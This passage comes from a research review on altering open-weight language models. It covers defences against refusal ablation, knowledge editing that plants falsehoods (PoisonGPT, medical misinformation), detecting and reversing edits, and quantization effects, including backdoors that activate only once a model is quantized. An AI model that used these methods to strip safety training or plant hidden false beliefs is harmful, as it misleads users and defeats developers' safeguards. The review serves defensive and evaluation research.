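A developer can also mislead the person making the edit. Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues planted decoy directions that spoil the estimate of the real refusal direction, which cut the success rate of one attack on Llama 3 8B from 89 to 18 percent. Mark Russinovich proposed letting the edit remove refusals but making the model give false answers to most hazardous requests, so that it still doesn't provide competent help with them. A legitimate researcher who removed the refusals would receive the same false answers.

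These effects are large, but most of the defences protect against someone who estimates a refusal direction. They may not help against methods that don't use one, such as the method that cut Gemma 4's refusals to under 1 percent, and Young recommends testing them against such methods. Young also notes from earlier work on safeguards for open-weight models that small changes to an attack can show that a defence claimed to be durable is not.

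A defence against one kind of change often does not protect against another. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested five defences against harmful fine-tuning, all on Llama 3.1 8B. The defences lowered the success of fine-tuning attacks by up to 26 percent, but refusal ablation still succeeded 79 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent on an undefended model. Training the model against simulated ablation lowered the success of ablation by 34 percent but did nothing against fine-tuning. When this training was combined with the best of the five defences, fine-tuning attacks still succeeded 43 percent of the time and ablation 67 percent.

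The paper concludes that defences will remain easy to exploit if they suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in place. Developers could instead filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data. Refusal ablation would then produce a model that complies with harmful requests but lacks the knowledge to help, much like the smallest code model in the experiment by Carleo and colleagues.

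There is some evidence that safety measures during pre-training help models resist ablation. Young (2025) cites a study by Shashank Agnihotri and colleagues in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a full set of these measures resisted ablation better than versions trained with only some of them. In the same study, training a model only to refuse gave the weakest protection. One small model is not enough to show that this would work on large ones.

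Filtering is also limited by what developers want their models to do. Hadley argues in CTC Sentinel that a system that reasons like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives. Developers can leave out documents about particular weapons more easily than they can remove the general chemistry or programming skill that makes a model useful. Someone could also supply the missing documents in a prompt or train the model on them.

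### The risk depends on the base model

Refusal ablation takes about the same effort whether or not the model can do anything dangerous. The harm an edited model makes possible depends mostly on what the original could already do, how well its refusals worked, and whether the user can act on its answers.

A model's own ability matters most directly in cyberattacks, because a model with the right tools can carry out many of the steps itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites evidence that success in cyber tests rises steadily with a model's general capability. Open-weight models are also getting closer to the best closed ones. Import AI (2026) reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

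Refusals may matter little even for a strong model such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it jointly in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to CTC Sentinel. It failed to gain control of the target in any of 41 difficult tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best comparison models succeeded in 20 on average.

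TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the two agencies also found Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Removing its refusals would probably change little for this kind of request, because Kimi K3 was limited in these tests by its skill, which ablation does not improve.

Biological weapons differ from cyberattacks because a person has to do the laboratory work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes models' help in biology as more uneven than in cyber, varying widely between stages of the work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which 20 people with no expertise each had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Half used Kimi K3 and half used Beam, a new model whose developers wanted to assess the risk of releasing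 it. One person accounted for about 85 percent of the Kimi group's combined score, and the report concludes that neither model gave novices material help.

The trial had no group without a model, so it compared the two models but did not measure how much either one helped. Each model also kept whatever refusals it had, so a version without them could have helped more if some participants failed because the model would not answer. With ten people in each group, the trial cannot rule out a moderate effect.

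*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that the effect also depends on who uses the model. Lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, but remain limited by their expertise and the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. States gain less in relative terms because they can already do much of the work, though a modest improvement could still matter when they combine it with specialists and advanced laboratories.

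A large model is also harder to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But Hadley points out that anyone with enough hardware could host a version with its refusals removed and sell access to it, and users would then need only an account.

Developers can measure much of this risk before release by removing the refusals from their own model and testing what it can do. Hadley recommends that every developer of a leading open-weight model do this and publish the result, but knows of no major release where the developer has done so.

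## Can a fact, true or false, be written into a model's weights?

Knowledge editing tries to change one fact in a model and nothing else. Developers want to use it to correct errors and outdated facts without retraining, but the same formulas can also insert false statements.

### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Researchers who edit models describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". They treat a feed-forward layer as a memory for such facts. Its first weight matrix, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns a token's vector into a longer vector k, the key. Its second, W, turns the key into a value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. On this view, the key at the last token of "Space Needle" identifies the landmark, and the value contains what the model has learned about it.

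The evidence comes from causal tracing, an experiment by Meng and colleagues. They run the model three times on the same sentence. The first run is normal. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and the model usually can no longer give the right answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) repeated this with the Space Needle, and the probability of "Seattle" fell from 92 to 0.1 percent. The third run keeps the noise but restores one activation to its value from the normal run. If much of the lost probability returns, that activation must carry information about the fact.

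Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 statements on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points, and attention outputs for only 1.6. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

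### ROME's formula

ROME gives one key a new value. Let k\* be the key for the subject and v\* the value that makes the model complete the sentence with the new object. The edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The term v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix gives now. C is a matrix of statistics on the keys that ordinary text produces, estimated from Wikipedia. It is large along directions that many keys use, so multiplying k\* by the inverse of C tilts the change toward directions that other keys rarely use. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly.

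Suppose keys and values have two entries each, and W returns every key unchanged. The landmark's key (1, 1) gives the value (1, 1), and the editor wants (1, 6). Ordinary text uses the first entry more than the second, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25, and the rows of W change from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 5). The landmark's key now gives (1, 6). The value for the common key (1, 0) changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the value for the rare key (0, 1) changes from (0, 1) to (0, 5). Without C, the formula would have shifted both by 2.5. The edit still affects any key that overlaps with the landmark's, which is why errors tend to appear first in facts about similar subjects.

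Such a change is rank-one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that many of these studies use, W holds about 1.1 percent of the weights. ROME changes nearly all the weights in W, but two vectors with about 20,000 numbers in total describe the whole change.

### Many edits at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can handle about 100 times as many facts as earlier methods. Its formula for each layer is

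Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where Δ is the change to W, the columns of K₁ are the keys of all the facts to edit, V₁ holds their new values, and K₀ holds keys from ordinary text. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces the new value to be exact, while MEMIT looks for the best compromise between new and old values. With the numbers from the example above, MEMIT would move the landmark's value to about (1, 3.8) instead of (1, 6), and would disturb the other keys less.

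AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), removes the compromise. It uses the same kind of projection as refusal ablation, but applies it to the edit. A matrix P keeps only those directions that the keys in K₀ do not use, so PK₀ = 0. If the change to W has the form ΔP, then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

and every preserved key gives the same value as before. Real keys use every direction a little, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused when the keys hardly use it. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only the sample of text that went into K₀.

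All these methods edit a fact in only one direction. Teaching a model that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple does not teach it that the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook, which needs a separate edit.

### Editing works where the fact is not stored

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, a method meant to locate where a model stores a fact, barely predicted where editing the fact would work best. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between a fact's tracing result and the success of its edit was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse when tracing located the fact there. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

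Meng and colleagues had found that tracing and editing agree, but they compared averages over many facts, and middle layers do well on both measures on average. For an individual fact, tracing often pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, and the edits succeeded anyway. This is probably because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong new value in one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. An edit may override the old fact without erasing it.

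### How well do edits hold?

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact test set from false statements that a model initially finds unlikely. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new object a higher probability than the old one. On GPT-J, single ROME edits succeeded 99.9 percent of the time on the original wording and 99.1 percent on rephrased prompts. Answers about neighbouring subjects, which should stay the same, were right 78.9 percent of the time, down from 83 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statement did as well on the first two measures but left only 10 percent of the neighbouring answers right.

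Problems appear as edits accumulate. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the table gives the resulting CounterFact scores in percent.

| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred, rephrased prompt | Neighbouring facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
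| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did much better than the others but still lost more than 20 points on neighbouring facts, which its guarantee evidently did not cover. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed these three scores. It also found that AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer model families such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, and that performance held up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made models worse at general tasks and changed which requests they refused, although the edits were unrelated to safety.

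This damage, rather than the compute required, limits how much anyone can edit a model. At the rate estimated earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, a modifier would need more than 200 million edits to reach the one-third mark.

The success rates depend on a lenient way of testing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers, then tested them like any other question-answering system. Six methods had an average success rate of 38.5 percent on a Llama 2 chat model, compared with about 96 percent in the usual tests. The usual tests feed the model the correct words of the answer as it generates, so an early mistake doesn't affect the rest, and they cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. When an edited model has to stop by itself, it may repeat the new answer over and over or contradict it. One model, asked when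 April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the intended "April 1st" and then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

The average of 38.5 percent understates how well weight editing works, because it includes two methods that keep their edits in added components, one of which scored 1.2 percent. ROME and MEMIT scored 59 and 55 percent on the same model, and 69 and 65 percent on Llama 3. But after 1,000 single edits in sequence, both scored at or near zero on all three models in the study. These tests did not include AlphaEdit.

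Some edits that seem successful teach the model only an association between words. For example, an edited model may output "Paris" whenever it reads "Space Needle", even when the question asks where the landmark is not. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models with negated questions and concluded that most of the apparent gains come from such shortcuts. Edits can also fail in models that reason before answering. *CRANE* (2026), which studied reasoning models that handle images, describes edits that destroy the format of the reasoning and others that the model's own reasoning contradicts.

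### Planted falsehoods

In the best-known demonstration, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under a name one letter away from the original developer's. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the edit is hard to detect, because ToxiGen has no questions about the moon landing. The article gives example answers but no success rate for rephrased questions, and the company was promoting a product for proving where models come from.

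In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (npj Digital Medicine, 2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues ran a much larger test of a rank-one edit like ROME's, using four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and 1,025 false biomedical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar. The edits made the false completion much more likely and the true one less likely, both for the original wording and for paraphrases. The falsehood also appeared in free text. After one edit, GPT-J described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts. Perplexity on ordinary text did not change.

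Han and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B changed its answer on 36 percent of questions from the US medical licensing exam after edits aimed at those questions, though a changed answer is not always wrong. They also report that the falsehoods persisted to the end of a conversation, as expected, since talking to a model does not alter its weights. Their most worrying result for safety is that the same kind of edit raised the success rate of harmful requests to Llama 3 from 2 to 58 percent, so a tool for changing facts can also weaken safety training.

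Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, separated common misinformation, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, from false statements that use specialist vocabulary. On Llama 3 8B, the editing method ROME inserted common misinformation in 90 percent of cases. The edited model also gave the false answer to 70 percent of rephrased questions and to 72 percent of questions that used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for vaccines. For specialist falsehoods, the figures were 52, 47 and 29 percent. A single edit linking poor performance in maths to women raised the model's bias scores on gender and on most of the other categories tested, including race and religion.

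Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed after these edits. Llama 3's score fell from 62.4 to 61.1 percent on yes-or-no questions and from 35.8 to 35.2 percent on general-knowledge questions. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found similarly small changes. Edits that corrected errors moved the scores by about as much as edits that planted them, so benchmark scores cannot be used to determine which kind of edit was made.

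### Does the model act on the planted fact?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a planted falsehood survives the follow-up questions, objections and related requests a user might make. The researchers used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to an incorrect law of gravity. One claim was that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. The researchers asked the model for smart oven code or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, told it that some of its training had been false, and had a second model argue against the claim.

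They compared AlphaEdit with a persuasive system prompt and with fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treat the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. If the documents average 500 tokens, this training takes about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times as much as one knowledge edit but five orders of magnitude below the one-third mark.

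| Method | Effect on related tasks | Under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Model uses the claim | Model often abandons it |
| AlphaEdit | Mostly none | Fails |
| Fine-tuning on invented documents | Model uses the claim | Model usually defends it, except for blatant falsehoods |

AlphaEdit often planted one consequence of a claim without the rest. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits, while the fine-tuning used whole documents. Still, AlphaEdit is one of the strongest weight-editing methods, and a falsehood that the model abandons when a user questions it is less dangerous than the success rates on fixed prompts suggest. Falsehoods added by fine-tuning held up better, and in a further test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they persisted even when the model was made to reason for longer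 before answering.

### Finding and undoing an edit

Anyone who has the original weights can easily find an edit. Han and colleagues suggest comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if any part of it changes. A harmless fine-tune also changes the hash, but comparing the weights themselves can distinguish it from an attack. A ROME edit makes a rank-one change to a single matrix, unlike fine-tuning a whole model, and subtracting the difference removes the edit. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that the subject of an edit can also be recovered from the weight change. An auditor could use this to check that a published update does only what its maker claims, but an attacker could use it to recover personal data that a developer had edited out.

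Without the original model for comparison, a single false fact is hard to find because the edited model answers everything else normally, so a tester doesn't know what to ask. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) work from the edited weights alone. They trained the unedited parts of a model on 600 examples of edited matrices until it could output the planted object for a matrix it had not seen. This worked for 96 percent of ROME edits on Llama 3 8B and 91 percent on Qwen2.5 7B, or 91 and 87 percent for types of relation absent from the training examples. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the method recovers "Paris" but not "Space Needle", which still narrows the search considerably.

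One way to reverse an edit is to split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and delete the largest. A ROME edit has to be strong to override the old fact, which puts much of the edit in those first pieces. Deleting up to 15 of them restored the original answer for 94 percent of edits on GPT-2 XL, 80 percent on GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63 percent on Qwen2.5, where the planted answer survived about a quarter of the time. Deletion also discards part of the original matrix, and the best number of pieces to delete differs between models.

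These experiments mostly concern one edit made by a known method. A model edited by several people may contain useful corrections as well as a planted falsehood, and *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) points out that removing every edit would erase both. It tries to locate individual edits in the weights and describes reversal as still hard. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that edits to quite different facts depend on the same small set of weights, so defenders could look for edits there.

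Falsehoods planted by fine-tuning may be harder to find. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to separate true statements from planted ones. The classifiers caught most planted claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event dated after the model's training data ended.

### Cheaper routes, and documented use

Someone who wants a chatbot to give false answers often has easier options than editing. Writing the falsehood into the prompt needs no change to the weights, and in tests by Chen and colleagues it planted common misinformation more often than ROME on four of five models. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* found that two simple methods could change medical advice, with models recommending ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. Attackers can also slip false text into a developer's training data.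 Even without tampering, according to *Generative AI and health misinformation*, models reproduce familiar claims against vaccines from their training data, with scientific-sounding explanations.

Editing, unlike prompting, stores the falsehood in the model file, so anyone who downloads the model gets the falsehood without seeing it. To reach many people, though, the attacker has to persuade them to use an altered copy when the original is free, and the copy must still be good enough to be worth using.

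PoisonGPT is the only one of these cases that was released publicly, and it was a demonstration. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes Huynh calling it "mostly an educational example with little impact". Hugging Face disabled the lookalike page after the company disclosed what it had done. Chen and colleagues suspect that people have already used editing to plant misinformation in open models, but they cite no instance. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because a single edited fact barely affects the benchmarks people use to choose models, and someone would have to ask the right question to notice it.

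## Does quantization change behaviour?

Unlike merging, refusal ablation and knowledge editing, quantization is not meant to change a model's behaviour. But it alters nearly every weight, and the rounding preserves some properties better than others.

### Rounding to 16 levels

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so a quantization program splits the weights into small groups, often of 32 to 128, and gives each group its own step size, called the scale factor. It then stores each weight as a whole number of steps. In the experiments in *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026), the scale factor is the group's largest weight, ignoring its sign, divided by 7. If the largest weight is 0.70, each step is 0.1.

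| Original weight | Number of steps | Stored number | Weight the model uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| −0.48 | −4.8 | −5 | −0.50 | −0.02 |

The error is at most half a step, which is 0.05 here. With 8 bits the rule divides by 127 instead of 7, so the steps are about 18 times finer and the error stays below 0.003. One unusually large weight makes the result worse for its whole group because it increases the step size that all the weights share.

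Plain rounding uses only the weights. Calibrated methods also run sample text through the model to find out which inputs the weights receive, and then try to preserve the outputs. Suppose the weights 0.33 and 0.04 always receive the same input, 1, and must be rounded to the nearest 0.1. Their combined output should be 0.37, but plain rounding gives 0.30. GPTQ, a widely used calibrated method, rounds weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error. Here it would raise 0.04 to 0.07 before rounding it to 0.1, giving an output of 0.40. The second weight ends up further from its original value, but the output is closer to 0.37. AWQ, another popular method, rescales the weights that multiply the largest activations so that they lose less precision.

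Calibration adds little computation. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) calibrated models on 100 passages of 512 tokens. Forward passes over that much text take about 7 × 10^15 FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter model, twice the earlier estimate for finding a refusal direction.

### Why local copies are usually quantized

People quantize models mainly to save memory. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs at least two 80-gigabyte data-centre processors at 16 bits but fits on one at 4 bits. A 14-billion-parameter model shrinks from about 28 gigabytes to 10, small enough for a consumer graphics card. Quantized models also run faster for a single user, because the processor reads every weight from memory for each new token and smaller weights take less time to read. In *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, Kadvani, Faujdar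 and Tallam (2026) collected timings in which 4-bit models answered one user 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast as the originals.

Patodiya writes that people who run a model locally usually download a quantized file from a public registry, such as the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models. Most of these files use GGUF, a format whose level names, such as Q4_K_M, indicate roughly how many bits each weight gets. Registry operators or volunteers often make these files, so the developer may have tested a 16-bit file while local users run a 4-bit one.

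### Ordinary ability

Quantizing a model to 8 bits reduces its accuracy only slightly. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models for *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024). An 8-bit floating-point format lost effectively no accuracy, and an 8-bit integer format lost 1 to 3 percent. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a newer model on 32 benchmarks. The 8-bit version scored higher on 17 and lower on 15.

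In the models of 9 to 20 billion parameters that Kadvani and colleagues reviewed, 4-bit quantization lowered scores by 0.4 to 1.4 points on general knowledge and by up to about four points on school maths. Many other published differences are too small to distinguish from chance. One common coding test, for example, has only 164 problems, so chance alone moves a score by about four points.

Models that reason at length before answering are more sensitive to quantization. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on six reasoning benchmarks and measured how much text the models wrote before answering.

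| Version | 4-billion model: accuracy | Reasoning length | 30-billion model: accuracy | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 72.5% | – | 74.8% | – |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | 61.2% | +43% | 75.6% | +43% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 71.6% | +12% | 74.6% | +4% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 73.2% | +8% | 74.1% | +14% |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 67.1% | +49% | 74.7% | +19% |
| 3-bit, AWQ | 45.7% | +276% | 68.4% | +33% |

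With at most 100 questions per benchmark, differences of a point or two are noise, but the large effects are clear. Calibration greatly improved the small model's accuracy at 4 bits. The larger model kept its accuracy under plain rounding but needed 43 percent more text to do so. Longer reasoning can cancel the gain in speed. On one benchmark, the small model took 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 at 4.

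Below 3 bits, ordinary methods mostly fail on maths. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 4.8 percent of a set of maths problems after 2-bit GPTQ. Training the model further while simulating the rounding raised this to 78.3 percent, but this method no longer skips training.

Some published files do not work at all. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on programming problems and found seven that were useless, all low-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters. One responded to a request for a one-line function with "program9 demon1 bil mess". Patodiya rebuilt five of the files from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the files had not been corrupted. Calibrating the rounding raised one coding model's score from zero to between 76 and 113 out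 of 164 problems at three of the four quantization levels where it had failed. The same uncalibrated recipe worked on a smaller model from the same family.

### Refusals before and after

Studies of refusal disagree about how much damage quantization does, and even about its direction.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, quantized Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B with AWQ and sampled answers to harmful requests under six settings for how randomly a model picks its words. Llama complied with 18 to 30 percent of requests at 16 bits and 30 to 42 percent at 4 bits. Gemma went from 9–10 percent to 15–18 percent. The 8-bit versions complied almost as often as the 4-bit ones. Some other methods fine-tune the model during quantization, and with these the fine-tuning data affected compliance more than the rounding did. With ten harmful examples in that data, 4-bit Llama models complied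 with 71 to 85 percent of requests, compared with 17 to 42 percent when the examples were harmless.

Their repair method, Q-resafe, gives the original and the quantized model the same prompts and trains the quantized one to prefer the original's answers. It updates only the weights that matter most for safety. On one 4-bit Llama 2 model, updating 60 percent of the weights cut compliance from 42 to 1.8 percent in 1.2 processor-hours. Updating 20 percent left compliance at 14 percent. A version without training, which keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest, brought the AWQ model back to about its original rates.

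Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for quantized models that pass a quality check but are less safe. In nine of 51 combinations of model and format, the quality score improved or fell by at most two points, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the study's 11 GPTQ or AWQ models. Quantizing to the GGUF level Q4_K_M never changed the refusal rate by more than three points. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and a language model did the grading.

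Kadadekar's GPTQ and AWQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 21 to 23 percentage points less often than the original. By contrast, Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a copy of the same model quantized by simple rounding complied with 35 percent of jailbreak prompts, down from 45 percent for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its judgement had not improved. In a separate test, Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. The 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B continued with harmful content in 24 percent of cases, up from 18 percent for the original. A third model showed no significant shift in either test, and neither did any 8-bit copy.

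The two studies used different requests, but Kaya's main experiment suggests another reason for such disagreements. Kaya took the rounding error of each weight and used these errors to make altered copies of the model. Some copies had the errors shuffled, some had random noise of the same size, and others had every error reversed, so that a weight of 0.33 that rounds to 0.30 became 0.36. Refusal rates in the shuffled and random copies moved in both directions, and the average change was close to zero. The reversed copies tended to shift the opposite way from the quantized models, and doubling the errors made the shift larger. So refusal depends on the pattern of errors, which differs with the method, group size and software, and two people who quantize the same model to 4 bits can get different refusal rates.

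Rounding does not seem to erase the refusal direction. In the GPTQ and AWQ copies that Kadadekar examined, the direction's cosine similarity with that of the original model stayed above 0.97, even in copies whose refusals had collapsed. Kaya found that rounding moved activations along that direction even in copies whose behaviour had not changed, so the shift does not predict which copies will misbehave.

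If quantization weakens a model's safeguards, this mainly affects people who download the quantized copy and assume that it has kept them. It matters little to someone who wants a model without refusals, because ablation is a more reliable way to remove them.

### Knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes need a trained model to lose particular knowledge, such as private data or a copyrighted book. Retraining without the material is usually too expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning, a short round of further training that suppresses the material and is meant to leave everything else unchanged.

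Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that 4-bit rounding can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Across the unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities, models retained on average 21 percent of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83 percent after. The table shows results for one method used to unlearn the Harry Potter novels, scored by how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text.

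| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Same model after unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model looks like one that was never fine-tuned on the books, but at 4 bits it reproduces their text almost as well as the fine-tuned model. The last row shows that rounding alone does not raise the score.

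Quantizing to 4 bits can undo unlearning because unlearning has to change the weights very little, or it damages the rest of the model. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.33 to 0.31. At 4 bits both values round to 0.30, so the change disappears and the original behaviour returns. At 8 bits they round to different values, 60 and 56 steps from zero, so the change survives. Zhang and colleagues found that the knowledge also returned with GPTQ and AWQ. The same argument would apply to any change made of many tiny adjustments, possibly including some safety repairs, but their experiments covered only unlearning.

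Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though not in every setup. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found it on Llama 2 7B, again at 4 bits and hardly at 8. When Khan and Sohel rounded an unlearning adapter separately from the model, accuracy on the "forgotten" questions rose from 1–4 percent to 5–26 percent for the four unlearning methods that had worked. When they merged the adapter into the model first and used a different 4-bit format, the knowledge stayed suppressed.

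Making unlearning survive rounding tends to reduce the model's other abilities. Khan and Sohel's own method kept the forgotten material suppressed at every precision, but accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to under 5 percent, compared with more than 50 percent for the ordinary methods that forgot successfully. Newer methods do better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning largely held at 8 and 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports that less of the forgotten material returned after quantization.

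### Models built to misbehave once quantized

An attacker can exploit the difference between a model's full-precision and quantized versions. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), by Kazuki Egashira and colleagues, demonstrated a model that wrote secure code 82.6 percent of the time at full precision and less than 3 percent of the time after a standard 8-bit quantization. Eight-bit quantization is close to harmless unless someone has tampered with the model.

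The first attack worked only on simple rounding schemes. A follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), extended it to GGUF formats that search for the best scale factors, and tested three models and nine formats. The gap between the original and the quantized version was 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85 for inserting content of the attacker's choice and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. A single published model could show the behaviour when quantized to any of the nine formats.

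The attacker has to train the model, so the attack does use training compute. But ordinary rounding activates the behaviour, and the person who does the rounding may be a volunteer who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Someone testing the original file would find a normal or even unusually secure model.

Changing the quantization method does not reliably suppress hidden behaviour that quantization triggers. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found that switching methods strongly suppressed the behaviour in one family of models but not in another. It recommends comparing the original and quantized versions directly.

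### Testing the file that people run

An evaluation of the published weights therefore may not describe the model on a user's computer, and the simpler checks used in place of testing that model have each failed in at least one case. Quality scores did not reveal the loss of refusals in Kadadekar's nine cases. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text would probably miss some changes in behaviour. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama 3.2 3B, its predictions barely changed, but its compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. Rebuilding a file from the original weights proves where it came from but not that the model works, since Patodiya's five rebuilt files were authentic but useless.

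The same weights can behave differently if the file lacks the template that marks where the user's message begins and ends. Two community copies of a coding model solved 16 and 18 of 164 problems without the right template, and 98 and 101 with it.

Kaya recommends comparing every 4-bit copy with its original on the same prompts and running an 8-bit copy as a control. The control is necessary because individual answers are unstable. Rounding to 8 bits changed the verdict on 3 to 10 percent of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate, so a few new harmful answers are not enough to show that the overall rate has changed.

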